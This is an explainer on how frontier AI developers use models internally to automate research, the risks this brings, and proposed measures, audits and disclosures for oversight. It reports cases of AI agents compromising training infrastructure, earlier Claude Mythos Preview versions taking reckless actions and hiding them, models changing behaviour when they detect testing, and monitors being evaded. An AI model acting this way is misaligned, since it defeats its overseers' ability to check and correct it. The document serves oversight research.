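# What outsiders need to know about automated research and risk management at frontier AI developers

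## What happens inside AI companies and who is trying to watch it

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Policy researchers call them frontier developers. Their staff get each new model before the public does, often weeks and sometimes months earlier, and use it to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. This is called internal deployment, and it usually continues after the model is released. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments.

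Outsiders see little of this work. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on it with company researchers, officials and academics. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that anyone who wanted evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their own research, reporting laws have begun to cover companies' internal use of AI, and outside evaluators have tested some of the companies' internal systems. Whether that is enough depends on what the work involves and what can go wrong.

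### How AI research works, and what agents do in it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research in four stages. First, a researcher chooses an idea to test, such as whether a model would write better code if its training data contained more examples of debugging. Second, someone designs the experiment, which includes writing the code, fixing its bugs, and collecting or generating the data. Third, the experiment runs on one machine or many while someone watches for signs of failure. Last, the researcher analyses the results, which often suggest the next idea.

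If the change helps, the company may build it into a training run for one of its main models. Training sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines how the model behaves, and it takes a great deal of compute, or processing power. Training happens in phases. Anthropic first trained Claude Mythos Preview on web text, other datasets and synthetic data generated by other models, then trained it further to shape its conduct, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The later phases commonly include reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well.

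An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Agents can do anywhere from a little of a research task to nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, which it acknowledges are subjective.

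Agents have gone furthest in engineering. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In one incident there, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested settings one at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

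Agents also contribute directly to training. One company employee told the 2025 workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. Models filter training data and grade other models' answers, jobs that once needed human judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures running time rather than results. The choice of what to work on has changed least. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced.

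### Why risk can begin before release

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argued in 2025 that an AI company can endanger the public before it releases a powerful model, merely by possessing it or using it internally. This makes AI models different from cars, which are crash-tested before sale because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them. AI companies have largely copied the car makers' approach by testing models before release. METR considered such tests necessary, but objected that they do nothing about harm that happens earlier.

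The simplest case is theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can train away its safety measures or use it for their own AI research. Even if a company tells its staff to stop using a model, someone can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Keeping a model secret does not clearly make theft more likely. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and METR grants that secrecy offers some protection. However, outsiders cannot prepare for the theft of a model they have never heard of.

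Staff can misuse a model too, and they may have a more dangerous version than customers do. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make the public version refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in its biological risk tests. An employee with such a version could use it for a cyberattack or weapons work. METR added that society would probably not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

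The agents themselves could also be a threat if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. To do research, an agent needs access to the company's code, training systems and compute. A misaligned agent with that access could weaken a safety test, plant a flaw in the code or corrupt the data that trains the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. Toner and colleagues treated the danger as one of the more speculative on their list. It became harder to dismiss on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident shows that agents can get past the limits of the systems in which they train, though it is not evidence of a hidden long-term plan.

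Speed is a different kind of danger. AI systems might improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. This is called recursive self-improvement. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act in the outside world. The people at their workshop agreed that this was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Some expected each round of automation to speed up the next. Others expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit overall progress, however fast the other work went, or thought that researchers would keep finding new work that only people could do. Evidence may not settle the disagreement in time, because each side can explain away what the other points to. For example, some observers may expect AI to soon overcome an obstacle that others consider permanent.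 The participants still wanted better data.

Faster research also strains the people who are supposed to check it. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, while people lose the detailed knowledge they get from doing the work themselves. Agents could also narrow it, because they leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Only people with access to a company's internal records can measure which effect is larger there.

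### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

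In between, Anthropic learned that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, it decided against a general release and offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Some outsiders knew part of this before April because Anthropic had given the model to external testers, including government organisations.

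Anthropic's staff had come to rely on Claude Mythos Preview. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic wrote that it often ran the model with "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier ones, meaning more freedom to act and fewer check-ins. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions of it seemed to hide that they had done so. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. None of this appeared in the company's February risk report, its written assessment of the dangers its models pose, in which the most capable model was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

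A six-week delay is not unusual. Delaney and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release. For GPT-5, they could establish only that METR had access for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Shorter delays are somewhat reassuring, but less than they seem, because AI now progresses more in six weeks than it used to. Anthropic calculated in June 2026 that the length of task a model can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

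Outsiders often have to guess when a delay began. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures showing that its researchers' spending on AI rose steeply in late July. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, offered his "best guess" that this was when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### The public, evaluators and regulators

The public bears the risk, and in a democracy it ought to have some say in how far this work goes. METR argued that when companies impose risks on people, those people deserve to know what the companies are doing about those risks. OpenAI has gone further, writing that an informed debate requires people to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the companies, as well as to know about particular risks, incidents and safeguards. A summary is mostly enough for that purpose, since a voter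 can form a view on automated research without the source code of a monitoring system.

Independent evaluators need enough detail to check a company's account instead of repeating it. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside check in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This work requires access to systems and documents, which a company can grant under a confidentiality agreement.

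Regulators can demand information, and California, New York and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use. Regulators can also receive information that would be unwise to publish. Delaney and colleagues would have a company describe its defences against rogue employees in a confidential annex, because a list of access rules and monitoring methods would help a malicious insider. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some figures in confidence, such as how a company divides its compute, and perhaps publish them only as industry-wide totals.

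Some reasons for withholding information are commercial. A rival could learn of a new training run long before release from details of how a company allocates its compute. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a big shift of compute towards internal research could push competitors to hurry. A misaligned model could also use a published account of the monitoring system to evade it. These are fair reasons for giving some audiences more detail than others, but the more that goes only to regulators, the more the public has to take on trust. Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal duties to disclose could make companies more guarded in their informal talks with agencies, by giving company lawyers more control over what is shared.

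### Four kinds of information

These groups want to know about research progress, internal activity, risk management practices and incidents. Someone could test a released model for months and still have basic unanswered questions about each.

Research progress covers how fast a company's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI doing the research. Tests on a released model measure its performance but don't show whether research agents produced the latest gains. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains exceeded its earlier trend and attributed them to factors other than research agents. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. Outsiders had no way to reach their own conclusion. Chan and colleagues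 have proposed fourteen measures that would provide some of the missing evidence.

Internal activity means what models do inside the company, what they are allowed to access, and how long they run without a person steering them. For example, an outsider can't tell from the finished product whether a person read the changes that agents made to the code that trained the model. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other figures, the share of changes that human experts also review, at least for the systems that train frontier models.

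A company's risk management practices are its safeguards, its tests of those safeguards and its rules for when to stop. Outsiders need to know how much automation, with how little human review, would make a company slow down. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work whenever it finds the safety risk unacceptable. It did pause some of its reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, which gives the promise some credibility, but the company still decides case by case what is unacceptable. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress. The company has also reported figures on AI's role in its development work and on its ability to oversee its agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it has proposed no level at which those figures would trigger limits.

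Incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits or acted against its operators' intent. Customers can find out what a released model does wrong, but they have no access to earlier versions. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview seemed to hide their actions from the staff in charge of them. Outsiders could not have learned this, or how the staff found out, even with unlimited testing of the final model.

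## Fourteen proposed measures of automated research and its oversight

When Chan and colleagues published their fourteen measures in March 2026, most public evidence on automated research came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmarks don't measure how much research AI agents do inside a company or whether anyone checks that work, so most of the measures depend on records that only the companies hold.

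### How automation affects progress and oversight

The measures rest on a simple model in which automation can change both how fast AI improves and how well people oversee the research. These effects interact because each decision matters more when progress is faster. Approving the next training run could then produce a much larger jump in ability than it would today.

If agents speed up research on dangerous abilities more than research on safeguards, the safeguards will arrive late. Chan and colleagues think this could well happen, because safety is harder to measure than capability, and harder still when a model hides its misbehaviour. Several of the measures therefore compare safety research with other research.

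In the paper, a person oversees research if they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools a company has available for oversight. Oversight achieved is how much oversight people actually do. The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved. Capacity affects the gap only if the company uses it, and a company with plenty of skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money.

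Automation can raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Demand rises if agents make more mistakes than people or produce more work, and falls if they are more reliable. Capacity rises if agents take over routine tasks and help build better monitoring tools. It falls if the company employs fewer researchers, or if agents' results become too unfamiliar for people to follow. Researchers may also use the time they save to make models more capable, which increases the demand for oversight.

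The paper does not specify how much oversight is enough. People disagree about how much money and lost speed oversight is worth, so the paper covers only whether the need for it is growing or shrinking. This keeps the measures neutral but leaves companies and governments without a threshold for acting.

### Experiments on models and monitoring systems

Five of the measures come from experiments. The most familiar is performance on tests of research work, such as fixing software, replicating published papers or choosing which ideas to try. Rising scores mean that automation is becoming more feasible, and separate scores for safety tasks would show whether safety research is keeping up. However, real research has vaguer aims, takes longer and involves more coordination than a test, so a high score doesn't show how far away automation is. Tests also become less informative once models reach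 the top scores, as Claude Opus 4.6 had on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warned in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

A more informative experiment would give the same tasks to people alone, agents alone, and people working with agents. If the agents do best alone, people are no longer adding much to those tasks. If the mixed teams do best and the human's job was to check the agent, the result shows that checking still helps. The same result provides no evidence about oversight if the two split the work and never interacted. These comparisons are expensive, and hard to repeat because the next group of human participants will have different skills.

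To test its monitoring systems, a company could tell a model to sabotage experiments, plant hidden flaws or manipulate test results in a copy of its research environment, and measure what share of the attempts the monitors catch. A falling catch rate would mean that the company is getting worse at noticing subversion. Misalignment tests measure how often models deceive, cheat or sabotage without being told to, which the first experiment can't show. If they do so more often, the research needs more oversight. Many companies already run misalignment tests, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may be falsely reassuring.

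The fifth experimental measure, compute efficiency, tracks the pace of progress most directly. It compares the compute needed to reach a given test score this year and last year. If a company needs half as much, its efficiency has doubled. If agents were finding better algorithms and training data faster than people had, one would expect a large and lasting acceleration in these gains.

A jump in measured efficiency would not prove that agents were responsible, because human researchers might have had the ideas. The company might also have trained a bigger model, since some improvements save more compute at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. A company that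 moved from the smaller scale to the larger would measure a jump in efficiency even if nobody had a new idea.

Efficiency also doesn't measure the best result anyone can achieve. Models might need fewer resources every year to reach 50% on a test while the highest score stays at 75%. A company can estimate efficiency roughly from training runs it has already done, but an accurate figure may require it to train extra models that it will never use.

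### Surveys of staff

The simplest survey asks researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task, how many hours it saves them, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Higher estimates suggest more automation. If the team that trains new models gains more than the safety team, that would suggest capabilities are advancing faster than safety.

People are poor judges of their own productivity, though. They may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it. Surveys can also miss some of the largest gains, because a researcher who has handed a task over completely may stop thinking of it as part of the job. Anthropic has used a survey of this kind as evidence about risk. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample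 size, the framing of the survey and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Even an accurate answer is hard to turn into an estimate of progress. Anthropic has argued that overall progress would not double until AI raised productivity by roughly ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double once each researcher worked about five times as fast. A fourfold gain would therefore be almost enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from enough by Anthropic's.

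The other survey covers high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide compute between teams and whether to release a model. After each decision, staff would record what AI contributed, such as proposing the options, supplying the analysis, drafting the memo, warning of a risk that changed the decision, or making a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Staff would also rate how crucial AI's contribution was and describe their oversight of it.

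A rise in AI involvement would be a sign of automation in choosing what to do, where people still do most of the work. It would also make oversight more important, because a bad recommendation about a training run does more harm than a bad line of code. The kind of involvement matters as much as the amount. An AI system adds to human oversight when it spots a risk people had missed, but it may be replacing that oversight if people accept its recommendations without challenge.

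The survey answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't show whether the decisions were good. The company chooses which decisions count as high-stakes, so it could leave out awkward ones. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to existing approval forms, so that staff answer them at the time rather than from memory months later.

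### Records of daily research

A company could measure how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on their screens. The software would separate ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, from work with AI, such as instructing agents, reviewing their output and fixing their mistakes. The company would report the average share of time spent on each activity. A steady shift from doing the work to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation in practice. Time spent on review is also a rough measure of how much human oversight takes place. If review time stayed flat while agents' output doubled, each piece of work would get half as much human review time on average.

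Time spent is an imperfect measure of attention. The software can't distinguish ten minutes of careful reading from ten minutes of scrolling, and it misses any thinking that researchers do away from their desks. Time spent can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a shift in company priorities. Many employees would object to software that monitors their screens, so a company would have to decide what data it keeps and who can see it.

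Defects that escape review come closest to measuring the oversight gap. A company would randomly sample agents' work, including code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of training runs that agents had monitored. For each item, the company would record who reviewed it and how, any defects, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before the work went into use. More escaped defects would suggest a wider gap. If the amount of review had stayed the same, they would also suggest that agents' work needs more checking than before.

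An example with invented numbers shows why the volume of work matters. Suppose agents at a company write 1,000 code changes a week and people review 90% of them, which leaves 100 unreviewed. A year later, agents write 4,000 changes a week and people review 40%, which leaves 2,400. If 2% of unreviewed changes contain a defect, the number of defects people miss this way rises from 2 a week to 48.

| Invented example | First year | Second year |
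|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes per week | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that people review | 90% | 40% |
| Changes that people review | 900 | 1,600 |
| Unreviewed changes | 100 | 2,400 |
| Defects in unreviewed changes, at 2% | 2 | 48 |

People at this company now review 1,600 changes a week instead of 900, and the agents' defect rate is still 2%. A company that published only its defect rate would report no change. To get back to 2 unreviewed defects a week, the agents would have to cut that rate to less than 0.1%.

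Companies can count only the defects that someone has found, so the true defect rate is unknown. Tests and reviews designed to catch human mistakes may miss the kinds that agents make. Companies may also disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific analysis, or about whether a quick glance counts as a review.

Open-source software offers some evidence that the last problem is real. Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield examined more than 2,000 public AI code repositories for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In both early 2024 and mid-2026, a second person reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. For AI-written changes, they fell to 36% of the early 2024 level. Cleaner code might explain some of the decline, and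 open-source projects differ from company research. But a company could report a steady review rate while its reviewers read the code less and less closely.

The last of these records is a count of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, by sabotaging an experiment, planting a hidden flaw or concealing misbehaviour. For each attempt, the company would record the model, the task, how freely the model was working, how staff found out, and how much damage it did or could have done. The company would also judge whether the model was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. More attempts, or more serious ones, would mean the research needs more oversight, even if the company stopped them all.

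The count depends on how well the company detects incidents. Better monitoring can raise it even if the models stay the same, and a model that gets better at hiding can lower it. The sabotage experiments help in interpreting the count. Ten incidents at a company whose monitors catch nearly every planted attempt are less worrying than ten at a company whose monitors catch a third of them, although real attempts may be harder to catch than planted ones.

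### Staff numbers, compute, spending and permissions

One organisational measure is the number of AI researchers in each team, their seniority and how much their performance varies. A falling headcount could mean that agents are replacing researchers, and would leave fewer people to check the work. A widening performance gap could mean that some researchers get far more out of AI than others. But headcount also depends on funding and the job market. It may even rise until shortly before full automation, because researchers become more valuable as long as some essential part of the work still needs them.

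The distribution of compute is how a company divides its chips among training new models, running experiments, testing, serving customers, and running agents for its own staff. A shift towards internal agents would suggest more automation, especially if their share grew faster than the share for customers. If both grew together, the company might just be getting bigger.

Companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan their hardware, which gives this measure an advantage over surveys. However, if agents become cheaper to run, their share of compute may fall even as they do more work, and a surge in customer demand can shrink the internal share even if research hasn't changed. Companies may also categorize the same activity differently. For example, a company that runs agents to generate training data could count that compute as training or as internal use.

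Capital share is a cruder version of the same idea. It is the cost of compute for research and development as a percentage of all research and development spending, including salaries:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

Capital share should rise as machines take over work that people used to do. It would also rise if the company trained a larger model, paid more for chips or wasted compute. The breakdown of compute use helps distinguish these causes. If capital share and the share of compute for internal agents rise together, automation is a likely explanation. If the extra compute went into training, the company may only have trained a larger model. Companies already separate capital and labor costs for budgets and taxes, so capital share is among the easiest measures to calculate.

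Permission lists set out what agents may do and who has to approve it. The relevant actions include changing code that is in use, starting training runs, releasing models and opening sensitive data. A company that lets agents do more of these things without approval is probably automating more and probably needs more oversight. The company has to set permissions before an agent can act, so the list can reveal a change before its effects appear in other records.

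Written rules may not match practice, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A permissive list might also be reasonable if agents had become much more reliable than the people they replaced. A list is therefore most useful alongside the survey of high-stakes decisions, which covers what AI actually did.

### What is practical and what is sensitive

Chan and colleagues rate each measure for feasibility (how easily someone could collect it) and sensitivity (how much a company might lose by sharing it).

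| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on research tests | High | Low |
| Comparisons of people, agents and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Sabotage tests of monitoring | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on productivity | High | Low |
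| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Researcher time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Researcher numbers and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | High | Moderate |
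| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The measures that are easiest to collect and publish are mostly the least informative about oversight inside a company. Test scores and staff surveys take little work, and good results help with marketing and recruitment. Records of defects and subversion attempts bear much more directly on the risk, but they take more work and could embarrass the company. If disclosure is voluntary, outsiders should expect plenty of test scores and survey results but few of these records.

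The paper recommends that companies track three things. To compare progress in safety and capabilities research, they can start with tests and staff surveys. To measure the extent of automation, they can use researcher numbers, compute and capital share, which are fairly straightforward to track. For oversight, the paper recommends starting with high-stakes decisions, researcher time and permission lists, then adding subversion incidents and finally defects, which take the most effort. The advice to start with high-stakes decisions is somewhat at odds with their low to moderate rating in the table. The answers are easy to collect, but it is hard to agree on which decisions to include.

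Under the proposal, governments would collect confidential figures on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents and capital share, as well as compute. Outside organisations could estimate researcher numbers from sources such as LinkedIn and compute from company spending. They could also write the time-tracking software and design common surveys, which would make results easier to compare.

Companies have since begun to publish some of this. OpenAI has released figures on its own research agents, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research work, the oversight of agents and the division of compute. The most informative evidence may remain private. Anthropic gave METR access to a large amount of internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then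 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful because, it said, the information could speed up other developers.

Published figures also have limits that better data collection will not remove. Many of the measures record automation that has already happened, so by the time a trend looks alarming there may be little time left to respond. Progress may also not rise steadily with automation. Agents could take over nearly every task while one remaining human job, such as setting the direction of research, limits the pace of progress. If agents then took over that job, progress could accelerate sharply while the figures barely changed. A company that feared regulation might also understate how much it had automated, so the proposal calls for outsiders to corroborate the results or collect some of the data themselves.

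### When a number should lead to action

The fourteen measures don't establish whether a company should slow down if, for example, it reports that unreviewed defects have risen from 2 to 48 a week. This is Bodkin and colleagues' main objection, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge much of it. A blog post about Chan and colleagues' paper, also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, says that someone still has to work out what to do as full automation approaches.

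Companies have thresholds but state them in terms that are hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. The fourteen measures could provide evidence about either threshold, but neither corresponds to a particular value of any one measure.

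People who have seen the internal evidence can disagree about whether a company has crossed a risk threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic also appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

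A more exact number would be easier to apply but might measure the wrong thing. When Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, one complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of runaway progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since suggested limits tied to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the contribution on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in using loss. For example, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, through which models gain much of their skill at coding and science.

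Unlike the fourteen measures, Pachocki's proposal makes permission to go further depend on progress in oversight, so a company whose oversight had fallen behind would have to catch up before continuing. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good enough monitoring.

### Testing whether people understand the work

The other objection from Bodkin and colleagues is that none of the fourteen measures tests whether people understand the research. Chan and colleagues' own account of oversight says people must understand the research before they can control it. Sabotage experiments mainly test automated monitors. Records of defects show poor understanding only after something has gone wrong. Time spent on review shows that a person looked at the work, but they may have learned little from it.

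There are signs that human understanding of code is declining. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors than those who didn't, and they were not significantly faster on average.

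As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose the comprehension audit, which resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors would work inside a company for months, with access to its code, documents and plans. They would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They would choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in output with fewer review comments. The auditors would study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody had time to cram.

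At the meeting, which might last ninety minutes, the team would explain what it built, why it made the main choices and how the work could fail. Members could use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one person present would need to understand each important part of the design, code and research process thoroughly, and know the results well. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

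The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal, and no individual would face discipline for a poor result.

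The paper illustrates this with a fictional team whose software runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and all the automatic tests passed. When the auditors ask about experiments that stop early, the team leader replies that the software excludes them. In fact, the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so it could choose a model from an unfinished experiment as the best. Nobody in the room knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails.

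Another fictional engineer passes despite a mistake in her analysis, because she can explain what she did and which parts are uncertain. An audit tests understanding rather than quality, so a company would need other checks to catch bad research by people who understood it.

Random audits would be good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, and the failures are independent, the chance that *n* audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. A small programme could therefore easily miss a rare but dangerous gap in a company's understanding of the most important part of its code, unless auditors had reason to look there.

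Audits supply the definite stopping rule that the fourteen measures lack, but a company whose researchers understood everything could still be moving too fast for governments, or its own safety work, to keep up. The rule also depends on the auditors' judgement about which gaps matter. The few organisations with enough expertise to make that judgement mostly rely on the companies' goodwill for access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer legally required audits by auditors the company does not choose.

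The proposal is to begin with a pilot of at least 22 audits at one company. Two auditors would work full time for about three months, spending roughly 1,000 hours in total. They would also need about 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving them access. A failure in the pilot would not require the company to stop anything. If every team passed, the company could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions had been too easy.

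## A proposed disclosure list for models used inside the company

Most of Chan and colleagues' measures need months of record-keeping before they reveal a trend. Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions that a developer could answer now about the models its staff already use. It could answer them in a system card, a separate public report or a confidential report to a regulator. METR's June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, covers much the same subject. Charnock and colleagues draw on METR's work when they raise one of the hardest objections to their own proposal, that companies required to publish bad news may stop looking for it.

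### Which models count

Earlier papers defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the company that built it. Under that definition, a model no longer counts once it is released, even if the company still uses it to edit training code. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include writing training code, generating training data, testing other models and doing safety research.

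Their reason is that most of the risk comes from what a model is allowed to do inside the company, whether or not customers can use it too. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for systems that only the developer has. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge how capable those systems are, and so how much damage a thief could do with one.

They expect nearly all unreleased models to meet their definition anyway, because a company will almost certainly put its best model to work. That is probably right, but the definition misses a finished model sitting in storage, which does no privileged tasks but could still be stolen. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) stresses this danger.

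Delaney and colleagues would require a company to report on a system only if it were riskier than anything the company had released, because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a training method that made misalignment harder to rule out. This reduces paperwork, but if a released model's job changed from answering programmers' questions to launching training runs, the company might not have to report the change, depending on how it interprets the rule. Charnock and colleagues would require a report on any new privileged use, even if the company thought its earlier safety argument still held.

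### Fifteen questions in four categories

The table paraphrases the list and marks the four items that Charnock and colleagues would put first.

| Category | What the developer would report | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones | |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests of AI research skills | |
| Capabilities | Share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models | |
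| Capabilities | Where internal models differ most from public ones | Yes |
| Usage | What kinds of tasks the models do | |
| Usage | How long they usually run without human steering | |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Yes |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place | Yes |
| Safety mitigations | How the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards | |
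| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the models | |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits | |
| Governance | Rules for staff and ways for them to report problems | |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours it watches for, and what it would do about them | Yes |
| Governance | How it reviews and updates its practices | |
| Governance | Roughly how many staff have access, and how senior they are | |

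Answers to the questions about capabilities would show how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Outsiders would want to hear early about a sudden jump in hacking ability, like the one Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview. If an internal model is a modified version of a released one, outsiders can also infer something about its safety training. Knowing which models helped build others would make it easier to trace a bad trait, since a model can pass traits on through the data it generates.

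The compute question needs revision. The developer would report a percentage for inference, the running of trained models, averaged over the previous month. This figure matters because extra inference compute can make a model perform far better than its training alone would suggest. However, Charnock and colleagues explain the question as a comparison between internally deployed models and public ones, and their own definition allows a model to be both. A company that used a single released model for everything could answer 100% or 0%, depending on how it read the question.

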